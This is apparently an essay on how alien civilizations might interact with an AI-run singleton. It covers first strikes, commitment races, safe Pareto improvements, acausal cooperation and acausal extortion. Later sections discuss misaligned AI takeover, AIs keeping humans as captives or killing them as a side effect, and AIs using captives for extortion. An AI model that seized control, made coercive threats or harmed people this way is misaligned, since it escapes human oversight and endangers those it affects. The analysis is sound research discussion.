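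Dam calculates how much the possibility of unseen parties weakens the case for striking first. In the example most favorable to striking, a neighbor is certain to attack in every period. Its attacks succeed 99% of the time, a strike against it succeeds 90% of the time, and a civilization left alone has a 90% chance of surviving each period. Over three periods, a civilization that strikes can expect to exist for 2.63 of them, and one that does nothing for 1.91.

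Striking is sure to remain the better choice only if the civilization thinks there is at most a 44.5% chance that some unseen party will act. Over two hundred further periods, that limit falls to 3.9%. Above the limit, the better choice depends on what the unseen parties would do, since they might punish or help the striker. Dam therefore recommends no particular course, but shows that advice based only on the two civilizations in view is incomplete. Ten of the sixteen analyses that Dam reviewed consider only those two.

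More civilizations also mean more possible attackers. Dam describes a game by Noemi Navarro and Jean-Christophe Pereau in which many civilizations discover the same planet, and each wants it destroyed but would prefer that another civilization do it. As the number of civilizations grows, the chance that at least one strikes approaches 1 − c/v, where c is the cost of a strike and v is the value of removing the threat. If the cost is a tenth of the value, the chance approaches 90%. The game assumes that attackers are anonymous, so it leaves out the punishment that Korhonen expects.

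### Commitment races

Two powers that overcome their fear of each other still have to choose one deal from the range that both prefer to war. Each wants the deal that favors it most, and each can try to get it by making a demand it can't take back. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve.

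In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo (2019) calls the contest to make a binding commitment first a commitment race. It affects agents that choose only by expected consequences. They make threats whenever they think the victim will give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves. Each therefore gains by committing early, before it learns what the other has done and while it still knows little.

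Kokotajlo gives the example of two AIs that each resolve to punish anyone who bullies them but define bullying differently. Game theory has several definitions of a fair deal, which can give different answers. Suppose two powers divide 100 star systems, and one of them has no use for more than 50. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, gives each of them 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each the same fraction of the most it could have gained, which is about 67 for the power that can use them all and 33 for the other. If both want only a fair deal, but each has sworn to fight anyone who demands more than its own preferred rule allows, they will go to war over the difference.

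DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives a simpler case. Two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a disputed resource, but each can check what the other has done only after a delay, so both may lock in the demand before finding out. Across cosmic distances, the delay could be millions of years. A promise to back down if the other side has made the same demand doesn't solve the problem, because the other side could exploit it by demanding more.

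For a singleton, lock-in may be a commitment of this kind. A regime that fixes its goals and bargaining rules in its first century has bound itself long before it knows which aliens it will meet. A rule such as "never give up territory" would keep the regime's own branches obedient, but it could start a war if the aliens had a similar rule.

Advanced AIs might not behave like this. Threats work only on victims who give in, so there is little reason to threaten an agent known never to do so. Kokotajlo accepts that threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people today, but expects them to be less rare among AIs, which could make binding commitments by editing their own code and might have less reason to protect a reputation. Kokotajlo is unsure how serious the problem is.

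### Making failed bargains cheaper

One response is to make failed bargaining less destructive, so that it matters less who is right about fairness. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, imagine two countries that send representatives to bargain over a disputed desert. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves both countries at least as well off as before, however the bargaining would have gone.

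*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives an example based on the game of Chicken, in which each side either presses its claim or yields. Before playing, the two sides agree to treat their choices as tokens and to carry out a different set of outcomes.

| Choices | Original payoffs (A, B) | Payoffs under the agreement (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
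| Both press | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| A presses, B yields | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| A yields, B presses | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both yield | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. The incentives are therefore unchanged, and both sides should play as they would have before. But every result is at least as good for both, so they can sign the agreement without settling who would have backed down.

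The extra value comes from an outcome worth 8 to A and nothing to B, which B would never choose alone. If A presses and B yields, they carry out that outcome and A gives B 3, leaving A with 5 and B with 3. If both press, they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a real fight and a 7 in 12 chance that both yield. Each then gets −2 on average.

The same idea suggests that two powers could simulate a war instead of fighting it. They would bargain as hard as ever, but if talks failed they would run a detailed simulation and accept its result, avoiding the losses of a real war. They would still need some way to make the loser comply. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies agreements that need only promises whose breach the other side can detect afterwards, such as a promise to disarm. Such agreements suit distant powers better than those that require inspection in advance, though detecting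 a breach might take millions of years.

Another proposal is a surrogate goal. A power builds its successor to care slightly more about some otherwise unimportant thing than about what the power really values, so that threats will target the unimportant thing and do little real harm if carried out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed this in 2016. Jesse Clifton's 2020 research agenda for the center, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, also discusses it among ways to prevent conflict between AI systems.

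Both sides have to want these arrangements, and they may not. Someone who expects a failed negotiation to do little harm may demand more, as people with insurance sometimes take more risks. DiGiovanni therefore expects each side to insist that the other make the same demands it would have made without the agreement. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) found conditions under which each side would choose to take part. But these include being able to verify how the other side would have behaved in different circumstances, which is much harder than checking what it actually did.

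A locked-in singleton might also be unable to use these methods. DiGiovanni gives the example of developers who forbid their AI to change its values without human approval. If a war killed everyone who could approve a change, the AI could not adopt a surrogate goal, even if doing so would clearly help. DiGiovanni suggests adding an exception for such cases. Whoever designs a singleton to last would have to decide on these exceptions early, before knowing whether the aliens exist.

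### Cook's models of conflict and trade

Cook's model for the Center on Long-Term Risk includes two toy calculations of how conflict or trade might change the stakes. In the conflict version, there is some chance that all the expanding civilizations within reach of each other fight for everything. Each wins with probability proportional to its territory. The winner gets all the space it could have reached if it had been alone, and the others lose everything.

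Suppose ten equal civilizations fill a region, and any one could have reached 60% of it alone. If they keep the peace, each holds 10% of the region, but if they fight, each has a one in ten chance of getting 60%, or 6% on average. War yields less on average because no winner can reach everything the losers held. For a total utilitarian, a high enough chance of conflict therefore makes universes with aliens matter so much less that it makes sense to act as if there were no aliens.

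This case is nearly the opposite of the war Millidge describes, since size decides the winner and nobody can hold out behind strong defenses. It also leaves out the damage from fighting. Cook calls it contrived and uses it only to show how much the conclusions depend on what happens when civilizations meet.

In the trade version, a civilization uses some of its resources for what another values and gets something it values in return. Galaxies are too far apart to ship much between them, but each side could do things in its own territory that the other cares about. Cook assumes the returns on possible trades follow an exponential distribution. In one case, 37% of the space held by others offers trades that return more than the resources put into them, and 14% offers trades that return at least double. In a more generous case, these figures are 90% and 82%. With gains that large, an average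 utilitarian who would otherwise act as if humanity were probably alone should act as if there were aliens to trade with. Nobody has evidence about which distribution is realistic.

### What a deal would leave of the singleton

The simplest deal sets a fixed border. The singleton keeps its goals and its rule inside its own territory and gives up any claim beyond it. Its neighbors might make it more secure. A change of government on either side could put the treaty at risk, so each power would have some reason to want the other to stay the same.

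A deal could also merge the two sides' goals. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, two AIs negotiate over how much weight a successor agent will give to each one's values. One demands 50%, and the other demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. If they agreed, the successor would pursue both sets of goals, in proportions that reflected their bargaining power.

Merging is most attractive when each side cares about what happens everywhere. Suppose one power wants no suffering anywhere, and the other wants as many minds as possible and does not care whether they suffer. Under a fixed border, the first can prevent suffering only in its own half, and the second may get few new minds outside its own. A merged successor could fill both halves with minds that do not suffer, which would give each side nearly everything it wanted.

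A successor that controlled both territories would also solve the commitment problem, since no separate power would remain to break the treaty. The handover would be dangerous, because each side would have to give up its weapons without being sure the other was doing the same. They might hand over control one region at a time, so that neither risked much at any step.

After a merger, the original singleton would no longer rule, but the successor would keep part of the original's purpose, perhaps giving it 40 to 60% of the weight if the two sides were as evenly matched as in the opening example. If lock-in works as its proponents describe, the successor could keep those proportions for as long as the original singleton could have kept its own goals.

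## Could they cooperate without ever making contact?

The deals described so far require the two sides to exchange messages, inspect each other or at least meet at a border. Most alien civilizations, if any exist, are too far away for that. Some philosophers and AI researchers think distant powers could cooperate anyway, because each could treat its own choice as evidence of what the others will choose, or predict the others well enough to respond to them. They call this acausal cooperation, since neither side causes the other to do anything. The argument for it comes from decision theory, the study of rational choice, and nobody can test it on aliens. If the argument is right, aliens that a singleton will never see could change how it behaves in its first century.

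### A gift to a stranger

Suppose two civilizations will never exchange a signal. One wants the universe to contain as much art as possible, and the other wants it to contain as little suffering as possible. Each can spend 1 unit of its resources on something in its own territory that the other would value at 3 units. For example, the first could relieve suffering in its territory, and the second could support more painters.

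If both give, each ends up 2 units ahead, and if neither gives, nothing changes. If only one gives, it loses 1 unit and the other gains 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma because each side does better by keeping its unit whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both gave than if both kept theirs.

An agent that follows causal decision theory counts only what its choice causes. Its gift can't influence a civilization that will never hear of it, so the chance r that the other side gives is the same whether the agent gives or keeps. If a gift takes 1 unit from the giver and is worth 3 to the receiver, giving is worth 3r − 1 and keeping is worth 3r. Keeping is better by 1 whatever r is, so the agent never gives, even if its gift would be worth a thousand units to the other side.

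Someone who follows evidential decision theory asks how well things are likely to go, given each choice. Let p be the chance that the other side gives if you give, and q the chance that it gives if you don't. Giving is worth 3p − 1 and keeping is worth 3q, so giving is better when

p − q > 1/3

Your choice therefore has to shift the other side's probability of giving by more than a third. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) applies this kind of reasoning to civilizations in parts of the universe that can never affect each other. Its general rule is that the shift has to be larger than the giver's loss divided by the recipient's gain.

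### Copies and near-copies

Giving is easiest to defend when the other side is an exact copy of you. Joe Carlsmith described such a case in *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023). In his example, you are an AI that always responds the same way to the same inputs, and you care only about your own money. You and a perfect copy are on spaceships flying in opposite directions, in identical surroundings, and each of you can take $1,000 or send the other $1 million.

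The causal argument is that you can't affect the copy's choice. If it sends you the million, you get $1,001,000 by taking the thousand and only $1,000,000 by sending the million. But you and the copy will make the same choice, so you can only get $1,000 or $1 million. Carlsmith adds that if you drew a kitten on your whiteboard, the copy would draw the same kitten on its whiteboard. In this case p is 1 and q is 0.

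A near-copy of you that has forgotten one childhood memory, or that reads the rules in a different font, will almost certainly still choose as you do. The link weakens as the differences affect how you each reason. Suppose that whatever one civilization does, the other is 80% likely to do the same. In the example above, giving is then worth 3 × 0.8 − 1 = 1.4 and keeping is worth 3 × 0.2 = 0.6. If they match only 60% of the time, giving is worth 0.8 and keeping 1.2. Giving is better only if they match more than two-thirds of the time.

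With more players, a weaker link between their choices can be enough to make cooperation worthwhile. Oesterheld discusses a game based on one that the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter ran with friends and colleagues. Twenty people each choose, without communicating, between adding $2 to everyone else's payoff and adding $5 to their own. They get $38 each if all are generous and $5 each if none are. Being generous earns you more if it leads you to expect more than 2.5 extra generous people among the other 19, which means raising your estimate of each person's probability of being generous by more than about 13 percentage points.

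Information about the other players can destroy the effect. In Oesterheld's version of the game, a postal worker who reads everyone's replies tells you that 18 of the other 19 players will be selfish. Your choice then gives you no evidence about theirs, so you may as well be selfish too. But the postal worker has told all the players something similar, which is why they are selfish. Oesterheld calls this principle "lack of knowledge is evidential power", and thinks it explains why this reasoning is of little use on Earth, where people usually know a lot about each other. A singleton would know almost nothing about civilizations beyond its horizon.

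### The case for counting only causes

Many philosophers think evidential reasoning is a mistake. The standard test is Newcomb's problem. A predictor that is practically never wrong puts $1,000 in a clear box. It puts $1 million in a closed box if it predicted that you would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that you would take both. Causal reasoning favors taking both, since your choice can't change what is already in the closed box. Evidential reasoning favors taking only the closed box, because people who do so almost always get the million. In a survey published in 2014, about 30% of professional philosophers favored taking both boxes and 20% favored taking one, and specialists in decision theory were especially likely to favor both.

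Evidential reasoning also seems to lead to silly medical decisions. Suppose people who chew gum die far more often of throat abscesses, but only because a gene causes both the abscesses and the taste for gum. Among carriers of the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die of abscesses, so chewing helps. A naive evidential reasoner would still avoid gum, because chewing is evidence that they have the gene.

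One reply is that the gene works by making people want gum, so once you have noticed whether you want it, a decision based on the medical study gives you no further evidence about your genes. Another is that the gene pushes people toward a choice, while you and your copy choose alike because you follow the same reasoning, as two calculators give the same answer to the same sum. Several decision theories recommend both chewing the gum and cooperating with the copy.

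I find the case for cooperating with an exact copy very strong, but it doesn't settle what to do about strangers. MacAskill and several colleagues have proposed a wager for people who are undecided between evidential and causal decision theory. They argue that if evidential reasoning is right, you should treat your choice as evidence of what a vast number of civilizations will do. Far more is then at stake than if causal reasoning is right, so even a modest probability that evidential reasoning is right should guide your actions. The wager would not persuade an AI whose designers had made it certain of causal decision theory. The wager also relies on comparing the stakes under the two theories, and there is no agreed way to do that.

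### When there are many civilizations

It would be surprising if two alien civilizations made the same choice two times in three. Oesterheld answers that there are probably a great many civilizations, so even a weak correlation can matter. If your giving makes it one percentage point more likely that each of a billion civilizations gives, you can expect ten million extra givers.

This leaves out the loss from civilizations that share your goals. Your giving is evidence that they will give too, and each one that does spends a unit it would have used for those goals. Suppose there are a million other civilizations that want art and a million that want less suffering. If you want art, your giving might raise the chance that each art lover gives by 1 percentage point, and the chance that each of the others gives by 0.5 points. You can then expect 10,000 art lovers to give up a unit each, and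 5,000 of the others to give 3 units each to art. Art gains 15,000 units and loses 10,001, including your own.

If the second shift were 0.2% instead of 0.5%, art would gain 6,000 and lose 10,001, and you should keep your unit. The decision depends on how much evidence your choice gives about civilizations with other goals, compared with those that share yours. In this example, that ratio also has to be above one third for you to give up your unit. The absolute size of the shifts doesn't matter, since halving both would halve the gains and the losses.

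Nobody knows how much evidence a person's decision gives about people with different values, compared with people who have the same ones. In *Implications of ECL* (evidential cooperation in large worlds, the field's usual name for this kind of correlated reasoning), Finnveden guesses that the ratio is at least 10%. At exactly 10%, a gift would have to be worth more than ten times what the giver gave up. Finnveden would be surprised if the argument recommended caring about aliens' values more than half as much as our own. Even at half, gifts worth more than twice what the giver gave up would be worthwhile.

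DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, expects the ratio to be low because agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values. On this account, humans and early AIs have little reason to act on the idea, and superintelligences probably don't either. Oesterheld had argued the opposite, on the grounds that a decision theory is a method for pursuing goals and works equally well for any of them. In Oesterheld's example, even twenty sadists playing Hofstadter's game for hours of torture instead of dollars would do best to cooperate.

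Oesterheld shows that agents with different goals can share a decision theory, but to cooperate they may also need to form beliefs in similar ways and start from similar evidence. Agents who do will often have similar histories and therefore similar goals. Supporters reply that very different agents still face the same abstract question of whether to adopt a general policy of helping others who reason this way. I doubt many minds would ask the question in that form, but an AI singleton is better placed to cooperate this way than we are. Oesterheld notes that the decisions of two AIs explicitly built on the same decision theory may correlate more closely than those of two humans, and other singletons may well be AIs.

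Partners may exist even if nobody else lives within reach. Cook's estimates of the chance that we are alone cover only a region the size of the observable universe, and space may be far larger. The Center on Long-Term Risk's model cites a calculation by the physicist Max Tegmark that, if space is flat, an exact copy of you exists about 10^(10²⁹) meters away, a number with a hundred billion billion billion digits. But if the universe is infinite and already contains infinite art and infinite suffering, we can't use ordinary arithmetic to show that a gift changes either total, and nobody has a fully satisfactory alternative.

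### How much would each side give?

Real civilizations would have more choices than giving one unit or none, so they would have to settle on an amount without discussing it. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem in which each side is unsure what the others want.

In one of Treutlein's examples, two kinds of civilization have equal resources, different goals and diminishing returns. Suppose that quadrupling the resources spent on a goal only doubles what they achieve. If each kind thinks that half of the civilizations that reason as it does have the other goal, it should spend half of its resources on the other goal. The table applies the same calculation to smaller shares. Both kinds can expect a small share at the same time, because each may reason most like civilizations with its own goal.

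| Share of like-reasoning civilizations thought to have the other goal | Resources each kind spends on the other goal | Gain for each kind |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 41% |
| 25% | 10% | 5% |
| 10% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

The gains shrink much faster than the share does, because each side both gives and receives less. If returns diminish even more steeply, the gains shrink more slowly, because the first small gift is then worth a great deal. A singleton that accepted this reasoning might therefore hand over half of its resources or almost nothing, depending on numbers it could only guess.

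Treutlein also proves that the civilizations can get everything possible out of cooperating only if they all maximize the same weighted sum of everyone's goals. Oesterheld recommends such a sum too, but the two differ on how to choose the weights. Rescaling everyone's goals to a common range can leave some civilizations worse off than if they hadn't cooperated. Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, partly because civilizations might think of it independently.

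The theory allows cooperation but doesn't identify which deal to expect, which is a weakness. Treutlein shows that any outcome that is better for everyone than acting alone can be an equilibrium, if each side has the right beliefs about how the others' choices correlate with its own. A smaller group might also do better by cooperating only among themselves, and cooperation between two civilizations can harm a third.

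### Reading the other side's program

Powers that reason differently might still cooperate if each could predict the other. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz worked out a precise version of this in 2004, called program equilibrium. Each player hands in a program that will choose on its behalf, and each program can read the other's code first. One such program gives if the other's code is identical to its own, and otherwise keeps. If both players hand it in, both give and each gains 2. A player who switched to a different program would face one that keeps, and would at best gain nothing.

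This works for causal agents too, because the code you hand in affects what the other program does. But it is fragile, since one extra space in the code would end the cooperation. A sturdier program simulates the other program and copies whatever it does. Two of these would simulate each other forever, so each also needs a small chance, say 1%, of giving immediately without running a simulation. The chain of simulations then stops after about 100 levels on average. The program at the last level always gives, and every level above copies it, so both sides give.

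Distant powers cannot exchange their code. Each would have to work out from physics and evolution which minds probably exist, model them in detail, and find some that would respond in kind. This takes far more knowledge than correlated reasoning does, because each side must know what the other wants and whether it will keep its side of the deal. Humans could not do this for a superintelligence. A singleton might, but Arbital warns that a detailed enough model of a hostile mind might subvert whoever runs it.

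### Norms without a treaty

A singleton could work out which rules most advanced civilizations would settle on and follow those, instead of modeling one mind at a time. Many might want powerful newcomers to respect borders and leave weaker neighbors alone, because every civilization starts out weak and none can be sure of being the strongest. Mistakes about particular minds would matter less, since the singleton would need only a roughly accurate picture of the whole population and some reason to think that others follow the same rules.

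Bostrom suggested something similar in 2014 for people who can't work out how to give an AI human values. In this "Hail Mary" approach, they would build an AI that tries to do what it thinks superintelligences elsewhere would want, hoping that beings like us built some of them. In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024), Bostrom suggests that the cosmic host, meaning whatever powers matter most on the largest scale, may already have norms, and that we should want any superintelligence we create to be a good citizen among them.

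Any list of such norms that people write is likely to resemble human morality, because that is what we have to work from. Real cosmic norms, if there are any, might include some that no human would guess and lack some that we consider obvious. A singleton that followed the wrong list would make sacrifices and get nothing in return.

### What would strangers want?

All three approaches require some idea of what other civilizations value. According to Oesterheld, a partner must care about the state of the world, including places it can never visit. Others must also be able to work out what it wants and have the power to provide it, and everyone must gain from the exchange.

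Working out what aliens want may be the hardest of these. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that human values are fragile, so leaving out one detail could ruin the result. A mind that understood everything we value except our dislike of boredom might repeat one perfect experience forever. Aliens trying to please us could easily make this kind of mistake, and we could easily make it when trying to please them.

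Aliens' simpler preferences are easier to guess. Finnveden thinks they probably prefer having more space, and neighbors who would rather make deals than fight. Many more of them might share our dislike of suffering than our idea of a good life. If ten times as many shared that dislike, but our choices gave only half as much evidence about each of them, the argument would multiply the value of reducing suffering by five, relative to pursuing our own idea of a good future. Finnveden also thinks that most questions about what to do for aliens can wait, because later generations will know far more about which values are common.

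Nobody could check whether a distant partner had kept its side of the bargain. Ordinary cooperation would fail under these conditions, because a cheat who goes unseen loses nothing. Under correlated reasoning, a civilization's choice is evidence of what similar reasoners will choose, even if nobody sees it. A civilization that makes only a token gesture should therefore expect token gestures from others. The partner it helps doesn't need to be able to help it back. If A can help only B, B only C, and C only A, each can reason that its own help makes it more likely that the next one will help too. But a singleton would never learn whether its help had brought anything in return, so it could never discover that the theory was wrong.

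### Imagined threats

If distant minds can make offers, they might also make threats. In acausal extortion, the victim predicts or imagines a distant power that will punish disobedience by harming something the victim cares about. No message arrives, so the threat exists only in the victim's own reasoning.

As with ordinary threats, the best defense is never to give in. Suppose the threatener loses 1 unit of resources carrying out its threat each time a victim refuses, and gains 10 units each time one obeys. If a share s of victims obey, its expected gain per victim is 10s − (1 − s), which is positive only when more than one victim in eleven obeys. Giving in would also be evidence that agents like you give in, which is what makes such threats worthwhile.

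A merely imagined threat gives no reason to act. For every power you can imagine that demands one thing, you can imagine another that demands the opposite, and you usually have no evidence that either exists. Humans can't model a superintelligence in enough detail to know what it would demand, so a person who worries about such a threat is reacting to something they made up.

Threats could still affect a singleton indirectly. A bargaining rule must specify what happens if there is no deal, and under some rules each side chooses its fallback to strengthen its own position. Treutlein shows that this can lead to worse results than if everyone had pursued their own goals. Treutlein thinks coercion should not matter between civilizations that never exchange threats, but leaves the question open. A singleton that adopted such a rule might in effect both threaten civilizations it never contacts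 and give in to their threats.

### Partners it will meet and partners it never will

Civilizations more than about 33 billion light years away can't threaten the singleton's territory, and the singleton can't learn whether they cooperated. Cooperation with them matters only to a singleton that cares what happens in places it will never see, so a dictator who only wants to rule this part of the universe has nothing to gain from cooperating.

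Civilizations that the singleton will one day meet can offer it practical benefits, such as a peaceful border. Two expanding powers that reasoned alike might each decide, long before either could see the other, to stop where their frontiers met and to leave younger civilizations unharmed. When they met, each could see whether the other had done so.

Seeing the other side would also remove the evidential reason to cooperate, as in the postal worker's game. Once a singleton knows how its neighbor has behaved, its own choice is no longer evidence about that behavior. A promise made in advance could then look pointless. Some decision theories deal with this by being updateless, meaning that an agent does what it would have committed to before learning the facts.

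Oesterheld explains the idea with a bet. A reliable predictor tosses a coin. On tails it asks you for $100. On heads it pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth $4,950 on average, which is half of $10,000 minus half of $100. After tails, paying only loses you $100, but an updateless agent pays anyway. An updateless singleton would likewise keep to its peaceful policy even after learning that it was the stronger side, because powers that reason alike would all have wanted that policy before learning which of them was stronger.

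### The decision theory it starts with

A singleton's response to all this depends on how it makes decisions when it locks in its goals. A causal singleton would accept some kinds of cooperation with agents it can't contact. Oesterheld imagines being told that someone will copy you tonight, and that tomorrow you will play Hofstadter's game with the copies. Even if you considered only what your actions cause, you would want to commit to generosity today, because the commitment would make every copy generous. By the same reasoning, a causal singleton would give its branches firm rules for helping one another before it launched them. It would also have a reason to become trustworthy to any aliens who were going to study it later.

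The commitment would not cover civilizations beyond the singleton's reach, because nothing the singleton does now can affect how they reason. A singleton that locked in causal decision theory would therefore never cooperate with them, even over trillions of years, and by its own standard it would have chosen correctly. An evidential singleton with goals that cover the whole universe might start spending resources on those civilizations' goals within its first few years. The two singletons would use their territory differently even if both kept their original goals perfectly.

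This gives AI designers a reason to care about decision theory before any lock-in, though not necessarily to settle it quickly. Finnveden worries that people or AIs might make unwise early commitments to get ahead of rivals, or might learn too much too soon and lose influence that depended on not knowing. Finnveden's suggestions include keeping early AI systems from thinking about these questions until they and we are better at answering them. Few people are working on the problem. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Overview* of the subject, which lists much of the published work, says the topic isn't currently one of the center's research priorities.

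A regime that protected its goals by forbidding its AIs to think about philosophy could accidentally rule out cooperation without contact. If the ban came before anyone had worked out whether to cooperate with distant civilizations, the regime would be left with whatever decision theory its first AIs had picked up in training. Letting later AIs reopen the question would weaken the lock-in, because an argument that could change how the singleton makes decisions might also change how it uses all its resources.

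## What would an encounter mean for people living under the singleton?

An encounter would probably come far too late to affect most people who ever lived under a singleton. The early end of the forecast by Hanson and colleagues is 200 million years from now, a wait of about eight million human generations and more than 600 times the age of our species. In their slower scenario, only 1% of expanding civilizations meet another within 19 million years, which is about 60 times the age of our species. Anyone with a normal lifespan therefore has no prospect of being rescued by physical contact, and little to fear from it.

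An encounter could matter to distant descendants, if the singleton lets people have any. It could also matter to minds that last indefinitely, such as people whom future medicine keeps from aging, or uploads, which are working copies of human brains that run on computers. And it could matter to people whom the singleton has stored as data and might one day run or rebuild. A stored person would not notice the wait, but an upload that ran a thousand times as fast as a brain would experience 200 billion years before the encounter.

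News from the border would be slow too. If two powers met 500 million light years from Earth, people on Earth would hear about it 500 million years later. Ships leaving the border at 80% of light speed would take 625 million years to reach them.

### What contact would change

What contact did for people would depend on who ruled them and whether it led to conquest, a stable border or a deal.

The first case is a takeover by a misaligned AI that nobody survives. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* roughly guesses that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing complete extinction, and that about half of living people would die in expectation. If the AI kept no records of humanity, no encounter could help or harm anyone from Earth. If it kept brain scans or DNA, a conqueror might rebuild people from these records or destroy the records along with the AI's machines. A stable border would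 leave the records where they were. A deal offers the most hope, because aliens who cared about extinct species might buy the records. Some people would not count being rebuilt as survival, and the 25% figure treats an upload as a death if the person would have objected to it on reflection.

A misaligned AI might instead keep some people alive out of slight concern, curiosity or the hope of selling them, but their lives could be bad. In *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that it would be horrible for an AI to value us as historical relics. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, they compare us to the screwworm fly, whose larvae eat living flesh. People who wanted to preserve the species would still gladly stop it from doing that.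 Similarly, an AI that liked having humans around might remove their capacity for loneliness or music.

A stable border would not help these captives, and could let their captivity last as long as the AI did. Conquest would expose them to the attacker's weapons, since a projectile that destroys a habitat kills everyone inside. A deal might free them or improve their conditions, but the aliens would bargain for what they wanted from humans, and aliens who collected rare species might want them for another zoo.

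People under an entrenched human regime would seem to have the most to hope for from an encounter, because an alien civilization would be the outside neighbor that Bostrom feared a bad singleton would lack. But only the few who already lived near the border could hope to cross it, and the regime could staff its frontier with loyal AIs and block broadcasts that showed how others lived. A border treaty might even strengthen the regime, because the aliens would want a partner that stayed in power and kept its promises. The regime's subjects would gain only if the aliens made better treatment a condition of the treaty.

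People who were flourishing under an aligned AI would have the most to lose. Conquest could end their way of life, and a border with an alien civilization would limit how far it could spread. They would also have to decide whether to spend some of their wealth on helping the subjects of worse rulers elsewhere. Solving alignment would not remove these dangers, and *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* lists catastrophic conflict among the problems that would remain.

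### Would aliens free anyone?

Foreign armies have sometimes ended dictatorships on Earth, but their soldiers were human and knew roughly what the people they freed would want. Nobody knows what an expanding alien civilization would want. It might itself be a misaligned singleton. Even an AI that served its alien makers perfectly would act on their values, so it might give humans no weight or make changes that humans would hate.

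War would also be a poor way to free people. In the campaign Millidge describes, the attacker bombards a galaxy for millions of years before landing anything, which would kill the people it hoped to free. A ruthless regime could make this worse by housing its subjects on planets, which are easy to hit, and keeping its machines in the moving habitats.

A liberator would also have to accept heavy losses. Wiblin points out that even an AI that wanted only paperclips would get more of them by converting and defending its own galaxy than by invading its neighbors. A civilization that objected strongly to what its neighbor was doing might be willing to fight anyway, but Wiblin thinks it could often get the same result with far fewer resources by negotiating or trading.

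Aliens who wanted to help would therefore do better to trade for good treatment. How much they had to offer would depend on why the ruler kept people at all. An AI indifferent to humans would give them up for anything it valued more than the matter and energy they used. A dictator whose whole purpose was to rule over people would demand much more, and might refuse any offer. So aliens would find it hardest to help the subjects of a human dictator, who are the people most likely to hope for liberation.

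If a rescue succeeded, its value would depend on how long the regime would otherwise have lasted. A regime built to last a trillion years that fell after one billion would have completed 0.1% of its term, and nearly all of its potential victims would be spared. But 40 million generations would already have lived and died under it. The prospect of alien rescue therefore offers no comfort about the next several million years to anyone deciding today whether to risk creating such a regime.

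### Captives as threats

If aliens cared about humans, whoever held the humans could also use them for extortion. An AI might threaten to kill or do worse to its captives unless its neighbors gave up territory. It might also carry out such a threat for another power that paid it to. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* concludes that in both cases the captives would probably suffer fates worse than death. It rates deliberate harm as unlikely overall, and puts the chance that such harm would kill many people after a takeover at about 8%. That figure also covers AIs that picked up strange preferences about humans during training. It is low partly because few powers may care what happens to a small, helpless group.

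This danger and the hope of a purchase both depend on some neighbor caring about humans. Otherwise nobody would pay to free them, and threatening them would achieve nothing.

A generous buyer could make matters worse even if no one made threats. Suppose a neighbor offered one star system for every million people an AI released. An AI that powerful could easily copy or breed another million people and ask for another system. To avoid this, the buyer could pay only for people the AI already held before it knew that anyone would pay, or it could pay the AI to stop making captives and send inspectors to check.

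Some payments to an AI for its captives would be hard to classify. If the AI would have left them alone anyway, paying it to hand them over is an ordinary purchase, but if it mistreats them only because somebody will pay it to stop, paying rewards the mistreatment. As with other threats, a power that always refused such demands would remove the motive for making them. But it would have to keep refusing even while an AI that wrongly expected payment hurt people the power cared about.

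### Could the chance of aliens protect people now?

Aliens could affect people alive today even if they never arrive. If a misaligned AI thought it might one day meet aliens who valued humans, it would have a reason to preserve some humans as soon as it took over.

Without some reason of this kind, an indifferent AI would probably kill everyone as a side effect of its other projects. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares explains that Earth would freeze if the AI enclosed the Sun in solar collectors. Living matter is also a useful fuel, and humans who had built one superintelligence might build another, which could become a rival. A commenter on the post responds to the last point, arguing that even a moderately advanced civilization could use less than a trillionth of its resources to bring the chance of serious human interference below one in a billion.

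Sparing people would take only a tiny share of the AI's resources. *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that it would probably slow the AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. The paper puts the loss at well under a billionth of all the resources the AI could ever use, which is consistent with how slowly galaxies become unreachable. Keeping people only as uploads might take a trillionth of those resources.

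Yudkowsky thinks we shouldn't expect an AI to spare Earth just because doing so would take a small share of its resources. *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* gives the example of Bernard Arnault, who is worth $170 billion. Leaving a gap in its solar collectors to let sunlight reach Earth would take as large a share of the AI's income as $77.18 is of Arnault's fortune, and Arnault would not send you $77.18 just because you asked. A commenter on the fatality estimates adds that even a single galaxy is a great deal in absolute terms. Someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of the grocery budget on apples. The reply is that people do make small sacrifices for weaker creatures, and that even fairly strict utilitarians would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain one more galaxy.

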